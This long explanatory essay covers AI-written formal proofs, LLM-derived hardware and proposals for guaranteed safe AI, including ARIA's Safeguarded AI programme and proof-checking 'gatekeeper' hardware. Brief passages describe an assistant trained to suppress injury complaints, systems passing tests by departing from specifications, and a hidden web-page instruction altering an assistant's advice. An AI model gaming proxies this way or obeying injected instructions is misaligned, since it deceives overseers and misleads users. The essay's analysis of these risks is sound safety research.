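The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small operating system that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to prove a theorem about the whole xv6 kernel and the programs running on top. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of code. The proof is so long partly because it covers the bytes of the compiled kernel, which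 also means that nobody has to trust the compiler. The work took 102 days, including developing the underlying theory from scratch. The researchers did not have to read the proof, because the proof assistant Rocq checks it. The trusted base still includes Rocq and a model of the computer's processor, shared memory and attached devices.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 on theorems that experts had already proved. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. A single difficult lemma can take an expert hours or days. The agent proved all the lemmas in about 380 hours, 79 per cent of them at the first attempt. It also proved all 318 theorems in a library about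 regular languages, where earlier AI provers had proved only about one in eight.

The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training, although it had no internet access and its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases. Kan and colleagues therefore also gave it 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, though similar proofs existed in Rocq. The model proved them all in under two hours.

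Breaking the work into lemmas is a large part of the difficulty, and in these tests experts had already done it. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) left that step to the agents. It adapted 43 software projects, with 2,705 specifications in total, and gave each agent 90 minutes per project to write the code and the proofs. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The hardest specifications needed long chains of lemmas that the agent had to invent. More time and newer models would probably help.

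Agents sometimes made the proof easier by changing the design. In five cases, they replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one, and proved all 250 specifications. With the original algorithms, the same agents proved only 201. The new code was correct but less efficient, a trade that the designers of the Core i7 mostly refused to make. However, agents rarely reconsidered a design once they started. They usually settled on their code in the first half of a run and kept working on the proofs, even when stuck.

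Small proofs are already very cheap. In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) found suitable loop invariants for 431 of 499 C programs, using a language model that anyone can download and run on one machine. Kaivola and colleagues had called finding invariants a black art, although the Core i7's 800-part invariant was probably much harder to find than these. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average cost of $0.62 for writing specifications and verifying C code, and contrasts this with the five months people spent on one parser for security certificates. The comparison is loose because a typical test program is probably easier to verify than the parser.

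### Hardware derived by a language model

Seger's IDV let Intel's engineers derive hardware from a clear description in proved steps, but few of them wanted to work that way. In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) have a language model make the design choices instead. The model first translates an English description into a formal specification, which they call a contract. It then develops the design by filling in blanks in a fixed set of rules. The software applies a rule only after Dafny, a solver-based verification tool, has proved that the model's choice is allowed.

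One of their examples is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers in registers *a* and *b*. The contract requires that

gcd(*a*, *b*) = gcd(*a*<sub>0</sub>, *b*<sub>0</sub>)

at every clock tick, where *a*<sub>0</sub> and *b*<sub>0</sub> are the starting values. The model splits the problem into three cases: *a* > *b*, *a* < *b* and *a* = *b*. For the first, it proposes *a*′ = *a* − *b*. Any number that divides both *a* and *b* also divides *a* − *b*, and any number that divides both *a* − *b* and *b* also divides *a*, so the greatest common divisor stays the same and Dafny accepts the step. Starting from 12 and 18, the circuit goes to 12 and 6, and then to 6 and 6.

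A circuit that did nothing would also satisfy this contract, so the model adds the requirement that *a* + *b* must fall. If the requirement applies at every tick, Dafny finds a counterexample, because the sum can't fall once the registers are equal. The model then limits the requirement to ticks when they differ.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 236 small design problems, 26 of which they found to be defective. Two Gemini models solved 202 and 201 of the other 210 with the method, and 198 and 200 when they simply wrote the code. The method hardly raised the success rate, but each finished design came with a proof that it met its contract.

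It made more difference on nine of the defective problems, where the description conflicted with the tests. Two systems that could see the tests passed between four and eight of these by departing from the description. Li and colleagues' method, which used only the description, passed none.

Dafny's proofs took only 4 to 13 per cent of the running time, so the extra checking added little time. But the method handles only one clock at a time, and an engineer still has to confirm that the contract matches the description.

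*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a far larger project by one researcher using consumer AI subscriptions. In five weeks, a small group of agents produced application code, a verified compiler and a processor design that was sent to a factory for a shared manufacturing run. No person wrote any of the RTL or reviewed any of the proofs. Hickey argues that proof used to add a lot of work but now saves work, because it lets one person safely direct more agents than anyone could supervise by reading their output.

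These projects weaken the Intel engineers' objection to IDV. A language model can work within strict rules without the company having to retrain its whole staff, and it can redo the proof when the design changes.

### Proving the wrong thing

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how often AI-written specifications are wrong. They took 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from Python software projects and used the known fixes to build a formal specification for each. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to resolve the issues without seeing the fixes. Ranges in the table cover three verification tools.

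| What the agent received | Issues resolved, according to hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Only the issue and the code | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Writing its own specification did not help the agent, although it could nearly always prove that its code met that specification. In a separate test, a panel of three language-model auditors accepted only 56 per cent of the specifications it wrote.

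Most of the rejected specifications left something out. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's bounding box from too few points. A correct specification requires every point to lie inside the box and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second condition, a program could pass by drawing an enormous box. More often, the model correctly specified one function but left out another that the fix also had to change.

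A correct formal specification is still much better than tests. When the agent had only the issue and the code, 85.0 per cent of its fixes passed the hidden tests, but only 58.2 per cent also passed an audit that searched for inputs on which they failed. Almost a third of the fixes that passed the tests were therefore faulty. (Ma and colleagues say about a quarter, but their 26.8 per cent is a share of all 500 issues.) With a correct formal specification, requiring a proof as well as passing tests lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points.

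### Would chip makers now prove everything?

Chip makers proved only selected parts of a processor because proofs needed scarce experts, broke when designs changed, and found few bugs that thorough testing had missed. AI weakens all three reasons. If an agent can prove a block correct overnight, the proof may be worthwhile even if such proofs rarely find bugs.

How much work AI-written proofs save depends on how much of a project's effort goes into proof. They would have saved seL4's developers a lot of work. On the AAMP5 processor, they would have saved only about 7 per cent of the hours, even if the proofs had required no human work, because engineers spent most of their time describing the chip. AI could draft those descriptions too, but somebody would still have to decide whether they were right.

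AI can help engineers decide what a chip should do by testing the specification. Ma and colleagues planted small errors in correct code and required the specification to reject the original faulty code and most of the altered versions. Li and colleagues had their system produce five designs for each defective problem. Whenever the description was ambiguous, at least two of the five behaved differently from each other. Such checks can show an engineer that a requirement is missing or unclear, but the engineer still has to choose what the chip should do. A better proof also can't establish its own assumptions, such as that memory keeps what programs write to it.

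Cheap proofs therefore remove much of the economic argument against verification where a good specification exists. Arm, for example, has a formal definition of its instruction set, and if AI agents can find the missing invariants, its engineers may be able to replace their bounded proofs with complete ones. A complete proof of a fast processor would be the best test of this. Power management and other parts that engineers describe mainly in English will benefit less until somebody specifies them precisely.

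### Proofs about the software that runs a model

Donaldson's new project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. Researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL are working on it. It is one of eight projects that share £22 million in British government funding under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme.

Donaldson likes this target because its specification is unusually clear. A transformer computes the next token as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. Real servers compute this function in complicated ways to save time, such as reusing earlier work when two requests begin with the same words and processing many users' requests together. A mistake could expose one user's data to another. Keystone's researchers want to prove that a fast server still computes the original function. Rounding may make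 this harder, because grouping requests differently can change the order of additions and therefore the result.

Such a proof would show that the server runs the model faithfully, whatever the model does. If a model's weights lead it to explain how to make a poison, a verified server will deliver that explanation correctly.

AI-written proofs help much less with trained weights than with code. Programmers usually have a reason for each line of code, and an agent can turn those reasons into a proof. Gross and colleagues suspected that much of the unexplained part of trained weights has no short explanation. If so, an agent has no short proof to find and must check huge numbers of cases, which is where Donaldson expects AI to help least.

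## How do proposals for guaranteed safe AI compare with what chips achieved?

Several groups of researchers want AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees of safety. Their plans look realistic for software, chips and machines with a few measurable limits, where people can specify what they want much as Intel could for arithmetic. The plans look much less realistic for a general assistant that must never cause harm. A British government programme set up to test the idea has shifted its focus since 2025 from physical systems to software security, though mainly for other reasons.

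### Hardware that runs only proved code

*Provably safe systems* (2023) starts from the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend Necula and Lee's idea of attaching a proof to a program. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, would reject any program without a proof that it met the chip's specification. Nobody would have to trust the program's author, who could even be a hostile AI.

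The same rule would apply to physical machines. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, orders its DNA from a laboratory and spreads it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only after checking a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful systems of this kind will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify. Neural networks would help discover useful methods, which AI would then rewrite as programs with proofs. So far, researchers have managed such rewriting only for small networks and simple tasks, but the forecast that AI would soon write difficult proofs was right.

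Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want people to stay in charge of specifications, with help from AI, and to start with goals that are easier to define than "don't drive humanity extinct". One such goal is computer security, because it is fairly easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

The plan also needs a worldwide standard for powerful chips, because if one large manufacturer sold GPUs that accepted unproved programs, people could run dangerous AI on them. Intel, by contrast, could verify its multipliers on its own, and it benefited even if its competitors did nothing.

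### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a broader family of approaches. Each system would need a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier could produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show that the network or each of its outputs is safe.

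They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked; 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
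| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets; 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state; 6: handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | 7: everything people might want in every situation |
| Verifier | 0: no measurable guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 4: automated search for failures; 8: a search that covers a known share of the possibilities; 9: a proof or a sound limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, but short enough for people to read and check |

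Dalrymple and colleagues require at least level 8 for the verifier. The valve's clamp would score 5 for its world model, 3 for its specification and 10 for its verifier. A two-line proof shows that the clamp keeps the opening between 0 and 100 per cent in any possible world, but the specification covers very little.

A high level for one part can't make up for a low level for another. In the solver competition, the proofs about drone controllers would reach level 9 for the verifier, but a second neural network modeled the drone's motion, which is roughly level 1 for the world model.

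### Verified AI

Dalrymple and colleagues also draw on an earlier research agenda called verified AI. Its authors, Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, identify five challenges:

- Model the environment, including people and things the designers didn't think of.
- Specify tasks such as recognising a pedestrian.
- Model the learned system, which may have millions of weights and may keep changing.
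- Build tools that can handle systems of this size.
- Design systems to be correct from the start instead of checking them afterwards.

Their main example is a car with an automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to recognise objects in camera pictures. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but engineers can specify that the whole car must keep a minimum distance from every object, and then work out what the network has to get right. A car that travels at 10 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 12 m to stop, so the network can miss a pedestrian 60 m away as long as it detects the person in time.

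This greatly narrows the requirement, but engineers still can't prove that the network detects every pedestrian within 12 m. They have to assume it, test it or use another sensor.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest using software to identify the assumptions about the surroundings that a safety proof needs, and having the car monitor them while driving. Intel's engineers similarly turned their assumptions about the rest of the Core i7 into automatic checks, but those checks ran in simulation, where a failure did no harm. A car needs a safe way to respond if an assumption turns out to be false on the road.

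Safety is harder to guarantee when it also depends on what other people do. If the model used to verify a self-driving car lets other drivers do anything, some of them can always cause a crash, so no car can pass verification. The model can instead assume limits on how they drive, but then the guarantee holds only while everyone stays within those limits. Engineers can also use probabilities, but then they have to know how often people behave in each way.

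### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, David Dalrymple began to put these ideas into practice as director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds. According to ARIA, he first wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He meant this to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its actions against a specification.

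The programme had three parts. Researchers would develop languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials. By April 2025, nine teams were preparing applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

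ARIA cancelled the £18 million part later that year, around the time applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought general AI models would soon be able to use the tools anyway, so there was little point in developing special ones. ARIA put the money into the tools instead.

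ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and concentrated on cybersecurity. The original plan relied on the possibility that companies would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, which would have given a gatekeeper a clear role. ARIA concluded that events had ruled this out. In May 2026, ARIA added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

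That month, ARIA offered £20 million for work on software whose main security properties would have computer-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and proving a component, a separate team spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for review. The programme includes attackers because a specification may be incomplete, real attacks may differ from those the builders considered, and assumptions may fail in use. Proofs did not rule out Spectre or the faults in the Core i7 for similar reasons. The programme has since chosen eight projects, including Keystone, and still accepts proposals.

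Much of the original research continues. ARIA let the existing application projects, including one on supply chains for medicines, run to their planned end. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some theoretical projects as closed and others as active, such as one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. ARIA still hopes to extend the methods to power grids and medical devices, either before the programme ends in 2027 or afterwards. For neural controllers, it is interested in certificates, which are functions like the car's spare distance *h*. AI would search for a suitable function, and a small trusted program would check it.

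ARIA's change of direction is weak evidence that the physical world is too hard to model, because its stated reasons concern the pace of AI and the politics of deployment. But the problems it now works on resemble those where proof has already worked. ARIA limits its claims to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that only send data to code, which excludes those that rely on deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks. It cites estimates that pure cyberattacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks.

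### What made proof work on chips

Proof worked best on chips when somebody had written a specification, the model matched the design, the circuit had a clear boundary, its surroundings stayed the same, and the company paying for the proof would also pay for a failure. These conditions come from a handful of successes and failures, so they are only a guide. The last condition probably matters less now that AI has made proofs cheaper.

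The table applies them to Intel's arithmetic circuits and to two imagined AI systems, one that controls a heated tank in a factory and one that answers questions from the public.

| Condition | Arithmetic circuit | Heated tank | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Manuals and an international standard | Temperature limit | No precise definition of harm |
| Faithful model | Generated from the RTL | Measured limits on how fast the tank heats | Would have to include people's reactions |
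| Clear boundary | Known inputs and outputs | A thermometer and a switch | Any text, which users can pass on to anyone |
| Stable surroundings | The proof covers every permitted input | Slow wear, which sensors can often detect | Users and attackers change their behaviour |
| Costly failure for whoever pays for the proof | Intel paid $475 million | The factory loses equipment and production | The developer pays for some harm, but much of it falls on others |

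### A controller for a heated tank

Suppose a neural network switches the heater on and off to save energy, and the tank must stay below 90°C. The engineer needs to know the worst case but doesn't need an exact prediction of the temperature. The heater raises the temperature by at most 0.5°C a second. After it goes off, the temperature can rise by another 3°C, because the heating element is still hot. The thermometer can read up to 0.5°C too low.

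A shield that checks the tank once a second can therefore switch the heater off when the reading reaches

90 − 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 86°C.

If the reading is just under 86°C, the true temperature is below 86.5°C. It stays below 87°C until the next check and then rises by at most 3°C, so it never reaches 90°C, whatever the network does.

The weak point is the assumption that the temperature rises by at most 3°C after the heater goes off. If mineral deposits make the heating element run hotter, the rise might be 5°C, and the tank could reach almost 92°C. But the controller can measure the rise each time and raise an alarm when it gets close to 3°C, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest. Engineers would also have to consider a broken thermometer or a switch that sticks. These are ordinary engineering problems, and the factory's owner has good reason to pay for solving them.

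The guarantee still doesn't establish that the whole factory is safe. It doesn't cover a leak or a fire elsewhere unless somebody adds those to the specification and the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers routinely write safety specifications when they design automatic controllers, which helps explain why this case is so similar to that of the chips.

### An assistant told to cause no harm

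Now suppose a user asks an assistant whether it is safe to take two medicines together. The same answer may help one person and injure another who has liver disease and didn't mention it. The user might also forward the answer to a friend with a different illness. Proving that the answer will not cause harm would require a model of everyone who might act on it.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem and consider requiring instead that a chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful. This avoids modelling the user but requires a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its weights. Harm is also vague, and people disagree about whether somebody has been harmed.

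Developers could use a measurable proxy for harm, such as how often users report an injury. But training could then reduce reports without reducing injuries, for example by making the assistant discourage complaints. The better an AI is at finding ways to satisfy a specification, the more accurate the specification has to be.

Another option is a learned specification, level 4 on the scale for specifications. Engineers could write the overall rules in logic and use neural networks to classify what counts as an injury or a threat. The verifier could then prove that the assistant never gives an answer that these networks classify as harmful. But nobody could prove that the networks classify harm correctly, so this task, the hardest part, would move into the trusted base.

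Engineers can still prove useful things about an assistant, such as that it can issue only certain commands or that the software running it keeps each user's data separate. But they can't prove from these properties that it causes no harm without a model of people, which they don't have.

### Can the world be modelled well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world were unrealistic in the near future. One proposal he disputed was a DNA synthesiser that requires proof that its products are safe for people. He thought the only precise way to predict the effect of a new virus would be to simulate it in a human body over several years. A 2022 simulation, one of the most advanced of its kind, covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

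The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Dickson cites scientists at Google whose map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

Omohundro replied that engineers can prove limits on a system without simulating it. He gives the example of an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. If *x* is the weight's distance from its resting position, *m* its mass and *k* the stiffness of the spring, then

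*m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*.

With *v* as the speed, the total energy is

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*².

The energy's rate of change is *v*(*m* d²*x*/d*t*² + *kx*), which is zero by the first equation. The energy therefore stays the same, and the weight can never be further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting position. If the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is 1 joule, the weight stays within 10 cm of that position, however long it swings.

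This answers the claim that long-term guarantees always need long simulations. But the approach depends on finding a simple quantity like energy, and nobody knows of such a quantity that would show whether a virus is harmless.

Omohundro replies more broadly that people don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He compares this to bridges, which engineers build with confidence because they follow tested rules. The same approach avoids the limits set by Rice's theorem, and it worked for chip timing and layout. His argument is convincing for things engineers can design from scratch.

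Designing a system to be verifiable doesn't help with people, viruses or software that somebody else has already written. A programmer can prove that a robot's program never runs two motors against each other. But to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in another company's database, the programmer would need an accurate model of that database, including the bug. Verifiable designs also have to replace existing ones. Omohundro himself expected society to replace its insecure systems only after large attacks, and Intel's engineers mostly rejected new working methods even when Intel had developed them.

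### Narrower properties and probabilities

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such objections partly by proposing narrower guarantees. They suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, rather than one whose every product is proven harmless. If experts supply a list of forbidden sequences, a program can compare each order with the list. Engineers can prove that the comparison is correct without modelling a human body. The guarantee would still be useful, although it wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

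Dickson's objection therefore works against a synthesiser whose products are all proved safe, but not against this narrower one. His point that a proof covers only a model of the machine applies to both. Someone has to check that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof and that nobody has altered it. The faulty processors at Google show that even honest manufacturers can't guarantee that every copy matches the design.

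Another way to ask for less is to accept some probability of failure. Suppose a verifier has proved that an AI is safe according to a world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the AI then stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *ε* is one in a million and the controller acts once a second, this gives about 92 per cent for one day but only about 2 in 100 trillion for a year. To guarantee 99.9 per cent for a year, *ε* would have to be about 1 in 32 billion. A real system might do much better, since many errors in a model are harmless, but a strong guarantee over a long period requires a very accurate model.

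Engineers can improve the odds for the heated tank by using generous margins and measuring how often the model's limits fail. Nobody knows how to establish *ε* for the assistant. New users, new attacks and the assistant's own influence on people could all make old measurements misleading. Dickson adds that an estimated risk is much less valuable than a guarantee when a single failure could be disastrous.

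Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require an accurate model of the world. If an AI can have such a model, they argue, people should be able to build one too. This is only partly convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose, while an attacker needs only one that works. The AI's knowledge might also be spread across weights that nobody can inspect, in which case it would provide only a level 1 world model.

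Proponents of guaranteed safe AI are more convincing when they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. For example, a developer who only tests an assistant assumes that future users will resemble the testers. A written world model at least lets others see and challenge its assumptions.

Dickson also expected AI's help to come too late, because AI would be better at proving theorems than at modelling and specification. AI agents are now much better at proving theorems than at writing specifications, which supports the second part of this prediction.

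### Attacks that nobody has foreseen

Adam Chlipala, one of the researchers behind Kami, points out that formal verification can address code injection, an important kind of attack, without anyone listing every possible attack. Critics sometimes object that such a list is impossible. In code injection, an attacker sends data that makes a program run the attacker's own instructions.

Suppose an online service adds positive numbers, and its developers have proved that the answer is positive for every possible request. If some request let an attacker run arbitrary code, the attacker could make the service return zero. That would contradict the proof, so no such request exists. The proof therefore rules out code injection without mentioning it, even by methods that nobody has invented yet. The same reasoning applies to any specification that forbids at least one thing the attacker's code could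 do.

This is probably the strongest argument for proof against very capable AI attackers, and it fits ARIA's new focus well.

However, the argument rules out attackers who gain complete control, but not necessarily those who gain partial control. If an attacker can make the service answer 5 when somebody asks for 2 + 2, the weak specification still holds because the answer is positive. A specification that required the correct sum would rule out this attack too. The proof must also cover the level at which the attack works. Rowhammer, for example, works below the level that most proofs about software cover.

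An attacker can also influence a language model without running any code. If the specification only requires an assistant's answer to be valid JSON, an instruction hidden in a web page could change the advice without violating the specification. Chlipala accepts that his argument does not solve the problem when the learned system is central to what the specification describes. It helps most when the learned part is separate and the specification describes what the surrounding system may do.

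### Proofs that depend on cryptography

Many of these designs also need cryptography. Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware to check digital signatures, among other things, before it lets a machine act. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Engineers can prove that a GPU only runs programs with a valid signature from the safety authority. To conclude that the authority approved those programs, they also have to assume that nobody can forge its signature.

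No one has proved that assumption. Cryptographers trust a signature method because many people have tried to break it and failed. A proof, without any assumptions, that forging signatures takes too long to be practical would also show that NP-complete problems have no fast solutions, which is still an open question.

Tegmark and Omohundro list protecting cryptography against AI as an unsolved problem. If an attacker could forge the authority's signature, the GPU would run the attacker's program even though every theorem about the GPU remained true.

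A GPU that checked the safety proof itself would not need a signature for that step. But proofs can be long (the one about the xv6 kernel has 1.6 million lines), so manufacturers would probably prefer to check a long proof once and sign the result. They would also need cryptography to recognise genuine devices and deliver updates. Designers can make a broken cryptographic method easier to replace, but the device normally needs a signature to check that the replacement is genuine.
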